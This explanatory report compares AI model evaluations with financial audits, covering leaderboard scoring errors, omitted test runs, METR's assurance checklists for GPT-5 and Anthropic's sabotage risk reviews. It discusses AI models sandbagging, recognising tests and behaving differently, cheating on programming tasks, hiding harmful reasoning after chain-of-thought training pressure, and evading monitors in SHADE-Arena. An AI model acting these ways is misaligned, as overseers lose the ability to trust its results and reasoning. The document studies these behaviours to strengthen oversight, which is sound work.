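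Errors in running the scoring program can be even harder to notice. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which had tested nine models on airline customer service with two agents, a general one and one built for the task. The general agent appeared to be 13 percentage points worse. But the scoring program ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way, and the general agent often ended its conversations differently. The program scored only 51% of the general agent's runs, compared with 98% of the other agent's, and the system recorded the unscored runs as failures.

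When Liu scored the unscored runs under the same rules, the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. The error affected both completeness and accuracy, because the leaderboard omitted the scores and recorded zeros in their place. Counting the runs would not have revealed the error, since every run was listed. Liu therefore suggests publishing the share of runs that received a score.

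The logs also contained errors. To find the correct outcome of each airline task, the scoring program carried out the right actions itself. The system recorded these actions as the agent's in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of those records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed it taking every correct step. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings within five weeks, but left the old figures in place.

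Kirgis and colleagues list other scoring problems that make models look less capable, such as counting refusals as failures. In the network test, a model that refuses to attack may still have the skill, and an attacker might find a way around the refusal.

### The missing runs

In the network test, the developer reports 46 successes in 1,840 runs, or 2.5%. The run log contains 2,000 runs and 100 successes, or 5.0%. The report has therefore left out 160 runs, 54 of them successful:

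| | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | 1,840 | 46 | 2.5% |
| Missing from the report | 160 | 54 | 33.8% |
| Run log | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% |

The omission could be an honest mistake. Staff might have assumed that every run longer than two hours had crashed and removed them all, even though some were slow attacks and the model did best when it kept trying. The effect is serious either way. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has about a 40% chance of at least one success at the reported rate, and about 64% at the rate in the log.

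As with the invoice list, a reviewer who starts from the developer's list and checks all 1,840 runs against the log will find no errors.

The reviewer should instead choose entries from the log and look for them in the report's list. Since 8% of the log is missing from the list, the chance that a random sample of 59 includes at least one missing run is:

1 − 0.92^59 ≈ 0.993

That is about 99%. The reviewer could find the gap faster by comparing the two totals, and a computer can match all 2,000 entries. Sampling is still useful when a person has to read each run, for example to judge whether the developer had a good reason to exclude it.

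If the developer removed only the 54 successful runs, the missing share would fall to 2.7%, and a random sample of 59 would include at least one missing run about 80% of the time. Sampling from the log's 100 successes works better. More than half of them are missing from the report, so tracing just five would find at least one missing run about 98% of the time. The reviewer should concentrate on successes at dangerous tasks when the developer claims a model is safe, and on failures when the developer claims it is useful, because those runs are more likely to be missing.

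When a reviewer finds a missing run, the developer should explain why it was excluded and apply the same rule to every run. A rule that staff set before the test deserves more trust than one they chose after seeing the scores. In this example, the difference between 33.8% and 2.5% is a warning, because runs that had really crashed would rarely succeed.

### Totals, revisions and wording

An accurate average can hide important differences. If 60 of the 100 successes came from one of the 20 simulated networks, the model broke into that network 60% of the time, although its average across all 20 was 5%. A company with a similar network would need to know the higher figure.

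Developers may also report the best of several results. OpenAI's launch post for Astra had a disclaimer that its scores were "the maximum at any effort". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that a draft for journalists gave 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and the published post gave 99.99%. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the published figure is close to its result at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better result.

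Forlini found other changes by comparing copies of the post that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of web pages, saved on the afternoon of the launch. The 2:23 p.m. copy listed a hallucination rate (how often a model presents false statements as fact) of 4.2% for Astra, and the 5:20 p.m. copy listed 2%. OpenAI later changed the figure back to 4.2%. A rival model's mathematics score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some changes favoured OpenAI's competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health test.

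OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. The reported hallucination rate fell by only 2.2 percentage points, but that halved it. An engineer at another AI company considered late changes normal and wanted developers to explain them. Without the Internet Archive's copies, a reader that evening would have had no reason to suspect that the figure had changed.

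The wording of a claim can leave out a condition that changes its meaning. In the sentence comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% with Astra's 0%, OpenAI states that Sol lacked production safeguards but not whether Astra did too. If Astra had them, they might account for some of the improvement. The meaning of 0% also depends on the number of runs, since 59 runs with no failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%.

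### Why there is no double-entry bookkeeping for test runs

In double-entry bookkeeping, a company records each transaction in at least two accounts. A $10,000 sale of pumps on credit increases both revenue and the amount customers owe. If someone deletes only one of these entries, the books no longer balance. Deleting both keeps the books balanced, but the customer still has the pumps and will probably pay for them. The company then receives a payment that matches no invoice.

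A test run normally has neither safeguard. Staff can delete it from the log without putting any other total out of balance, and no customer or supplier has a record of it. If the developer removed the 160 runs from the log as well as the report, the reviewer would find 1,840 runs in both, just as the pump company's report matched a ledger with the same omission.

The reviewer therefore needs records that somebody made for another purpose. Some possibilities, by analogy with shipping records and bank statements, are:

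- **Compute billing.** Suppose an average run uses 500,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The 1,840 reported runs should use about 920 million tokens. If the bill shows 1 billion, the other 80 million could be the 160 missing runs.
- **Access logs.** A server can record each request to the model, with the time and the account that made it. Requests from the testing team at times when the run log shows no runs would need an explanation.
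- **Version records.** A developer can calculate a digital fingerprint of each version of the model and its test software, and give it to an outsider before testing. If staff later change the model or the scoring rules, the fingerprint changes too.

None of these is a complete solution. Runs vary in length, so token use gives only a rough count of them, and the bill may include unrelated work. Cost records can also be wrong. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Liu found that the system had recorded exactly double the actual token use in 70 of 134 test batches and the correct amount in 46. A reviewer who estimated the number of runs from those figures might wrongly suspect that some had been left out.

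As with the pump company's delivery records, it matters who keeps these records. A cloud company's bill would be independent of the developer, but a developer that runs tests on its own computers may have no such bill. The next best records would then come from its finance or security department, unless senior managers arranged the omission.

A developer could make the reviewer's work easier by giving an outsider the test plan before testing begins. If the plan calls for 20 networks and 100 attempts on each, the reviewer knows to expect 2,000 runs. The system could also number the runs in sequence, so that deletions leave gaps, as with delivery notes. A developer could still run extra tests outside the plan, and probably only billing or access records would reveal them.

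The reviewer could also repeat the test. At the true rate of 5%, 500 new attempts would produce 25 successes on average, while the developer's report implies 12 or 13. Such a large difference would be hard to explain as luck, though it would not show which runs were missing. The reviewer would need access to the same model version and settings, and a test with dozens of long attacks on each network could be expensive to repeat.

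### What reporting standards leave unverified

McCaslin and colleagues designed the STREAM standard to make developers' reports clearer. Its first version covers question-based tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the design and scoring of the test, the model's version and settings, its performance, comparison with humans or another baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

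Many of the criteria match steps in the chain from test to claim. A report should identify the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of questions and runs, and the scoring method. For full credit, it should also state which scores would show that a dangerous capability was present or absent, and whether the developer chose those scores before or after running the test. Disclosing this would make it harder for the developer to move the threshold after seeing the results.

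Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. They chose relatively detailed reports, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their overall comparison, at least one report fully satisfied 8, and no report partly or fully satisfied 7. None of the three included an example question, a full account of how testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or a description of specific findings that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong.

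Newer reports can still omit basic details. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card did not give the number of questions in OpenAI's hallucination test. STREAM does not yet cover hallucination tests, but the number of questions is one of the simplest items on its list.

A developer can satisfy the standard and still publish a false number. In the network example, a report that states "46 successes in 1,840 runs" would satisfy a criterion on the number of runs, although the log contains 2,000. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a report can comply even if the test or the developer's conclusions are badly flawed. They expect readers to find such flaws using the reported information. Readers can recognize an unsuitable question format if the report describes it, but they can't tell that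 runs were left out if they don't know those runs took place.

Some details would also be dangerous to publish, such as questions about making a pathogen more harmful. STREAM allows a developer to withhold these details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. If the body only read the material, it can confirm that the developer's description is fair. To confirm the success rate, it would also have to compare the report with the run log, and the log with records that the testing team does not control.

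## August to October 2025: developers are asked to confirm what a review depends on

Some facts that affect an evaluation never appear in a run log, such as how the developer trained the model or whether its staff have tools that an outside reviewer lacks. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI models could cause catastrophes, began asking developers about such facts in writing. Its assurance checklist states the assumptions that its review depends on, and the developer confirms or denies each one. METR used the checklist first with OpenAI and then with Anthropic.

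### What OpenAI confirmed about GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes METR's three-week evaluation of the reasoning version of GPT-5. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically or sabotage their work, or to survive on its own outside human control. It based this conclusion partly on its estimate that the model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 15 minutes.

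Such an estimate would be too low if the model had deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). METR used another AI model to search the written reasoning from 789 runs for signs of this and found no clear evidence. But METR's staff read some of the reasoning themselves and found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach. In one run, it correctly identified the task as one of METR's.

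METR accepted that a sufficiently capable model could fake its evaluation results, but thought GPT-5 could do so undetected only if its abilities, its tools or the honesty of its written reasoning had changed sharply since earlier models. OpenAI was more likely to know about such a change, so METR asked it to confirm three main assumptions. The consequences listed below for a false answer are inferences from METR's argument.

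- **Training had not made the results misleading.** OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If this were false, both the low scores and the innocent-looking reasoning would be weaker evidence.
- **The model's ability to sandbag or sabotage research was not a large jump.** OpenAI answered that METR's results fitted the trend in training compute, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed. If this were false, METR could not rely so much on its experience with earlier models.
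- **METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence.** OpenAI answered that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance. If this were false, METR's estimate of 2 hours and 15 minutes might be far too low.

The answers mattered a great deal to METR, which had much higher confidence in its conclusions than in those of its earlier evaluations of unreleased models. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists the checklist as one of the advances. The public has seen only summaries. Sato, a METR employee, wrote that METR removed further details and specific language about the checklist before publishing its own report.

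In August, OpenAI answered that it knew of no technique that drastically improved performance. When METR repeated the exercise in November for a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI instead answered, according to METR, that it had shared any such technique. The difference in wording can matter because the August answer would be false if OpenAI's staff knew of such a technique, but the November answer would be false only if they had kept it from METR.

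METR wrote in November that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and assumed they were true. Many of its checks for underestimated abilities relied on those statements. METR therefore concluded that the risk was low if, among other things, OpenAI's answers were correct.

### The claim under review at Anthropic

The second review went further, because METR examined the developer's own risk report and could question the developer about it. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible sabotage risk. Sabotage risk here means the risk that the model would, on its own initiative, take harmful actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model writing code for Anthropic might hide a weakness in the code for a future model to exploit.

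Anthropic rested its case on three general claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that require it to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to another.

Anthropic then considered nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or leaking the company's secrets. It extended its conclusion to the slightly newer Opus 4.1, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

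The exercise was practice for future models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company's safety policy would require a similar argument for those above a certain level of ability. Opus 4 was below that level, so Anthropic did not need a favourable review to keep offering it. A company might answer reviewers less openly if a release worth billions of dollars depended on the result.

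METR began its official review on August 20, 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied existing internal material that included:

- the full risk report, without redactions
- a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, also without redactions
- sample data from earlier tests of the model's goals and behaviour
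- the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the policy's threshold for autonomy.

Anthropic also let METR talk to a source outside the company, Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model. However, Apollo could speak only about its own tests.

METR compared the full report with the public version. It found that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, and that the redactions were small and reasonable. METR's comparison helps readers because they can see that a passage is missing but not whether it is important. METR said that the only redactions material to its assessment concerned the differences between Opus 4, its predecessor and Opus 4.1.

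### What was on the checklist

METR asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each of ten assumptions, one of them in four parts, and to explain each answer briefly. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. The table groups the questions by subject. Its last column, which is not part of METR's checklist, suggests records a reviewer could use to test the answers.

| Subject | What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | Records that could test the answer |
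|---|---|---|
| Hidden abilities | Training had not silently reduced abilities relevant to the policy's thresholds. Anthropic had never seen the model sandbag during training, and its monitoring should have detected this. | Training plans and test results for earlier versions |
| Written reasoning | METR could see the raw reasoning. Anthropic had not directly trained it to look clear or acceptable, or penalised it for revealing misbehaviour. The model did not do large amounts of reasoning that left no text. | The code that calculated rewards in training |
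| Tools and access | METR knew of any surprising feature, tool or setting that affected dangerous abilities, and could get performance close to the best Anthropic had seen. | Settings and scores from internal tests |
| Other knowledge | Anthropic knew of no unusual reason to distrust the test results, and had shared everything essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. | Internal reports of incidents and concerns |

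Several items are claims of completeness. As with the invoice list, METR would have to check them against another source, such as the results of all internal tests.

METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers. An engineer who knew that an answer was wrong could then object. The review does not state whether Anthropic gave employees this access.

### Five requests for more detail

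After reading the answers and the unredacted report, METR asked for more information on five subjects. One was the accuracy of the AI monitors that looked for misbehaviour when Anthropic's employees used its coding tool. Anthropic relied partly on the absence of serious incidents, which is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them.

Anthropic gave METR evidence on this and included some figures in its own report. A monitor based on an earlier Claude model detected 50% of a set of simulated subtle attacks, at a setting that would flag about 0.1% of ordinary use. It detected 70% of some simpler attacks supplied by the UK's AI Security Institute. METR considered testing the monitors with its own examples of misbehaviour, but decided they were too different from what the monitors were meant to detect. It recommended that Anthropic test the monitors on known incidents or on models deliberately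 trained to misbehave.

METR also asked about early versions of Opus 4 that had sometimes played the part of a deceptive AI. Anthropic thought the models had probably learned this from published transcripts of its own research. Anthropic gave METR evidence about the behaviour and the steps taken to stop it.

Another question was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. This answer, as METR summarises it, is narrower than the question, because an employee could complain that a figure in a system card was wrong without alleging a breach of the safety policy.

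The remaining two requests were about the amount of computing power used in training and the pressure that training had put on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's answer about that pressure turned out to be wrong.

### The corrected answer on training pressure

Opus 4 can write out its reasoning, also called its chain of thought, before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, every Claude model since Sonnet 3.7 has offered this mode, called extended thinking. The written reasoning is important evidence about what a model is trying to do. For example, if a model writes "I will hide this bug from the reviewer", a monitor can catch it.

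Training can weaken this evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a grader rewards the ones it scores highly. If the grader takes off points whenever the model's reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Both earn the same reward, and someone reading the reasoning afterwards can't tell which the model learned to do.

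Suppose, for example, that a model with a harmful plan would mention it in 10% of its conversations. If each conversation is independent, the chance that 100 of them contain no mention is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, so finding no mention would be very strong evidence that the model had no such plan. If training has reduced the rate to 0.1%, the chance rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%, and finding no mention would be almost no evidence.

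Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked about its extent, Anthropic looked into it, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report.

In the published report, Anthropic says that training put some pressure on Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 that probably discouraged them from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It attributes the problem to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions. Nothing in either document suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead METR, and the people who prepared the original answer may well have believed it was true.

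The correction affected Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Part of the evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. With extended thinking on, Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task in its reasoning. That is good evidence that it could not hide a complicated plan, even after the training pressure. But METR pointed out that a model might not need a complicated plan. It might have learned in training not to write about certain goals, much as a person can avoid a subject without thinking about how.

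METR called this a significant issue, but still considered serious sabotage unlikely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and METR had experience with similar models. This argument seems reasonable for Opus 4, but it would be weaker for a more capable model, whose written reasoning might be one of the few remaining safeguards.

The finding also led Anthropic to change its training. Anthropic writes that it moved away from this kind of pressure in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and that working with METR accelerated some of the changes. In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it was still not training on the chain of thought. But the problem may have returned. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, has a section about exposing the chain of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot".

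METR found the error by asking for detail, not by examining training records itself. The correction came from Anthropic's own investigation, so it is still company-produced information. Neither document quantifies the pressure. Anthropic calls it "some" and METR writes of "a limited extent", so readers have to guess how much to discount the model's reasoning.

### Interviews with employees

METR also tried to check the answers by asking employees about the same subjects. It wanted people who had not seen the company's answers, since anyone who had just read them might repeat them. Anthropic asked for knowledgeable volunteers on its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately for one-to-one interviews.

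By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the interview and Anthropic's answers.

One interview is very little evidence. If an answer is wrong and 20% of the relevant employees know it, interviewing one person randomly chosen from the relevant employees has a 20% chance of revealing the error, and interviewing ten has about an 89% chance. But volunteers are not a random sample, and employees with something awkward to report may be more or less likely than others to come forward.

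Even many interviews can fail to reveal a mistake if everyone interviewed believes it. If METR had asked about training pressure before Anthropic investigated, an employee might have sincerely confirmed the original answer. METR would have had a better chance of finding the mistake if it had spoken to the engineers who wrote the reward code, and not only to people who had heard about it from them. Interviews are still a form of inquiry, and inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence in a financial audit.

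METR's two ideas also conflict. Letting all employees read the answers makes it easier for someone to object, but leaves fewer people who can give an independent account. A reviewer could do the interviews first and ask the company to circulate its answers afterwards.

### The estimates that METR could not verify

To argue that Opus 4 was not a dramatic advance on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute between them. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in training methods. It is the amount of computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods. Roughly:

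increase in effective compute = increase in computation × gain from better methods

Suppose a developer uses three times as much computation as before and believes its new methods are 1.5 times as efficient. It would estimate a 4.5-fold increase in effective compute. If the methods are actually twice as efficient, the increase is sixfold. Anthropic's report gives a fivefold increase as an example of a change that could put a future model outside the report's scope, so an error of this size could determine whether the conclusion still applies.

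Anthropic at first told METR only a little about its method. It later explained how it had estimated the gain from better methods, and said whether Opus 4's final score on a programming test fitted predictions from early in its training. METR could not directly verify the estimates.

An auditor faces a similar problem with the work of a company's specialist. METR learned something about the method, but an auditor would also test the data and the assumptions. A reviewer might check the amount of computation against records of chip use or cloud bills. The gain from better training methods is harder to check, because a reviewer would need results from training experiments with the old and new methods, and might have to repeat some of them.

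These estimates were also among the few redactions that METR considered material to its assessment, so readers could not see them. METR could not confirm them either. OpenAI's answer that GPT-5's results fitted the trend in training compute depends on the same kind of estimate.

### From 23 issues to 12

An earlier version of METR's review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version had 9 minor and 3 significant issues and no critical ones, METR's term for issues likely to affect the main conclusion.

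Some of the final 12 issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 must have disappeared. Anthropic had also dealt with some points that METR raised in conversation or in other messages. METR does not list the resolved issues, so readers cannot judge how many needed new evidence and how many needed only clearer wording.

Besides the objection about hidden goals, the final version of METR's review raised two significant issues. METR thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out that Opus 4 recognised tests of its behaviour and acted differently in them. METR also said Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions needed for some kinds of sabotage, mainly of safety research and training data. It noted that even current models might conceivably carry out these actions if the company took no precautions.

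One of the minor issues shows why two records that agree may not be independent. During training, Opus 4 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic penalised the cheating it caught. To check that the model had not just learned to hide it, Anthropic compared how often its classifier flagged the reasoning and comments alone with how often it flagged full transcripts. Anthropic expected the first rate to fall faster if the model was hiding something, but the two rates fell together. METR replied that it was not obvious which rate should fall faster in a model learning to conceal its cheating. Both rates also came from the same classifier, so they covered only the cheating it could detect.

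METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and thought more time might have settled some disagreements. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes.

### Comparison with management's written representations

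Financial auditors also ask management to confirm things in writing. The PCAOB's *AI 21*, which gives guidance on the current standard, AS 2805, includes possible violations of the law as one subject of these statements. According to the PCAOB, the statements confirm what management has told the auditor, document that it still holds, and reduce the chance of a misunderstanding. They are part of the audit evidence but do not replace the other procedures an auditor needs to support an opinion.

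An older version of the standard gives the example of dealings with related parties, such as a company secretly controlled by the chief executive. The PCAOB expected the auditor to carry out specific procedures to look for these dealings, and then to complement them with a written statement from management, even if the procedures found no problem.

METR's checklist has some similar benefits. A company that must confirm a precise statement has a reason to check whether it is true, and METR can compare the statement with later evidence. If Anthropic had told METR only in general terms that its training was sound, METR might never have asked about the pressure on the chain of thought. Here, the checklist's main benefit was exposing a misunderstanding inside Anthropic, which is close to one of the purposes the PCAOB gives.

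More depends on the checklist than on management's representations in a financial audit. When management states that all sales are in the accounts, the auditor has normally also traced some deliveries to the ledger. METR had no similar test of its own for some of the most important answers, including those about training pressure and effective compute. It therefore relied on the developer's statements where a financial auditor would have to use other procedures.

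A written answer also goes out of date. OpenAI returned its most important answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 10. Two days later, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its evaluations. At the end of an audit, an auditor would want management to confirm that its statements still held. According to METR (2026), OpenAI has since updated some of its answers for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

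An honest company is also less likely to answer a specific question wrongly. If asked "Was the training pressure negligible?", it would probably give an opinion. METR could instead ask for a list of every part of training in which the grader could see the model's reasoning, with the number of attempts it graded. The reviewer could then pick training runs from the computer system's own records, read the reward code for each, and check that any runs in which the grader saw the reasoning were on the list.

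## January to May 2026: reviewers compare claims with the evidence behind them

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and argued in two reports that the model posed very little risk of catastrophe. One report was about sabotage, like the pilot of the previous summer. The other had a section on AI systems that do research by themselves. METR reviewed that section and the sabotage report. It put questions to Anthropic, as it had with its assurance checklist, but also compared particular statements with the evidence behind them. One statement, about a survey of 16 employees, turned out to be wrong.

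### Two reviews of the sabotage report

On February 11, Anthropic gave METR a draft of the sabotage report with its proposed redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on March 3.

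METR published a separate review of each version. In the March 3 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it removed two significant and six minor issues. It listed the issues it removed, which it had not done in the autumn, when the total fell from 23 to 12. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic's first draft dealt mainly with harmful goals that a model might acquire in reinforcement learning, although such goals could also come from other stages of training. After the revision, METR dropped this objection and changed its verdict on the claim from "mostly agree" to "agree".

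METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. This is sensible, since a reader who sees only the corrected version can't tell how many problems Anthropic's own checks missed, and those may be the only checks the next report receives.

### What Anthropic told METR privately

METR rated Anthropic's claims for analytical rigor (the strength of the reasoning) and adequacy of information (whether Anthropic explained the evidence clearly and shared what it easily could). In March, METR found the information sufficient for every claim it rated, but it learned several important details only from private messages.

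One concerned the tasks Anthropic used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic had scanned them for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. This is a failure of completeness, like the unscored runs on the airline leaderboard. The unscanned tasks would probably resemble the rest if the scan failed at random, but the gap could matter more if it failed mostly on the longest and most complicated tasks. Anthropic had people do a basic check of the unscanned tasks, which did not seem more worrying than the others. METR had considered the lack of information a significant issue but downgraded it to minor after seeing the details.

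METR also learned that Anthropic's experiments with SHADE-Arena, the test of hidden side tasks, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than Anthropic had reported. Because the test measures a dangerous ability, METR became slightly less worried about the model, but it also became slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. Similarly, an auditor who finds a wrong invoice in a sample treats it as evidence that invoices outside the sample may also be wrong.

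In some cases METR accepted an answer where it might have asked for records. For example, it suggested that Anthropic analyse the transcripts of a test with impossible tasks to see whether the model wrote about its decisions to cheat. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR dropped the point. In a financial audit, inquiry of the company alone would not settle such a question, although METR considered this one minor.

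Anthropic had redacted five passages from the public version. METR read all five and thought that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it said in private messages. Readers of the sabotage report could therefore see where passages were missing, but would need METR's review to learn about the 4%.

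### The main disagreements in March

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it disagreed with Anthropic about the evidence on two major points.

The first was about Anthropic's tests of the model's goals. Many used invented situations, which METR expected the model could recognise as artificial. METR also knew of bad behaviour that made it doubt how much the tests would catch. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software for the two models and did not look for cheating in exactly the same way.

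The second disagreement was over how little evidence Anthropic had to set an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Its main evidence was the survey of employees. Anthropic wrote that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR objected that this overstated the result. According to Anthropic's system card, three participants had first answered that such a replacement was likely within that time and two that it was already possible. METR wrote that all five had changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them again. When METR looked more closely at the survey for its next review, it found that its own account was also wrong.

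### The survey behind the claim on automated research

METR began the next review on March 6 and published it on May 8. It covered Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. A model that could do research without people might help someone develop dangerous technology, or speed up AI development itself so much that safeguards could not keep up. In outline, Anthropic argued that:

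1. Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It was therefore not close to automating AI research fully.
3. AI research was an early proxy for research in other fields, so the model was not close to automating those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

Anthropic's models already scored near the maximum on most of its tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic could no longer learn much from them. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the first step therefore rested mainly on the survey. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic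 then sent direct messages to the other five to clarify their answers.

In the risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained in the system card that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But when METR asked for details, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it means this person's answer to the actual question is missing and can't be counted as a no.

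| | Likely or already possible | Unlikely | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Anthropic's summary | 0 | 16 | 0 |

METR could not have found this error by reading the published documents, because they agreed with each other. As with the training pressure on Opus 4, Anthropic corrected the error after METR asked a more detailed question. A reviewer with the 16 original answers and the messages could have checked the whole survey in perhaps an hour.

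### Four kinds of fault in one survey

METR grouped its objections by how serious they were. The table also sorts them by kind, using the auditors' terms by analogy.

| Fault | Kind | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as negative | Accuracy | Significant |
| Anthropic left the word "modest" out of its description | Accuracy | Minor |
| The lowest possible answer was "<50%" | Precision | Significant |
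| The wording suggested which answer Anthropic expected | Collection | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied a higher risk | Collection | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Collection | Minor |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their work | Reliability | Significant |

**Accuracy.** Anthropic claimed that all the participants thought the threshold was far off, so one exception in 16 makes the claim false. It would hardly have mattered if Anthropic had said "most". The missing word matters because the employees were asked about modest improvements, so they had not ruled out what a large effort could achieve.

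**Precision.** Even an accurate summary would not have supported a claim of very low risk, because an employee who saw a 1% chance of the model reaching the threshold and one who saw a 45% chance would both tick "<50%". Surveying more employees would not narrow that range, even if 1,600 of them ticked the same box. The pump company's auditor had the same problem with a single total for all debts over 60 days old. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting employees enter any percentage.

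Employees could tell from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy that requires stronger safeguards. The table containing the key question had a label about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do.

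The follow-up could push the result in the same direction. Suppose 3 of the 11 employees who first answered "unlikely" had also misunderstood the question and would have answered "likely" with an explanation. Their mistakes would have remained, because Anthropic followed up only with the other five. A company that rechecked only the invoices that increased its debts would make its debts look smaller in the same way, even if it corrected each one honestly. Anthropic could have avoided this by asking all 16 the same follow-up question.

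Employees may also find it harder to defend a worrying answer to a colleague than to tick a box. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations, which are themselves company-produced information. METR rated the follow-up as a minor issue. That seems too lenient for the survey alone, because the share of participants who thought the model could do the job or soon would fell from 31% to zero after the follow-up. The rating makes more sense for the risk report as a whole, because METR did not base its own conclusion on the survey.

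Having only 16 participants adds to the uncertainty. If they had been a random sample of employees and had all honestly answered "unlikely", as many as 17% of all employees could still have disagreed, by the same calculation as for a clean sample of invoices. METR also recommended that Anthropic describe what access the participants had to the model, and for how long.

### Can employees judge this at all?

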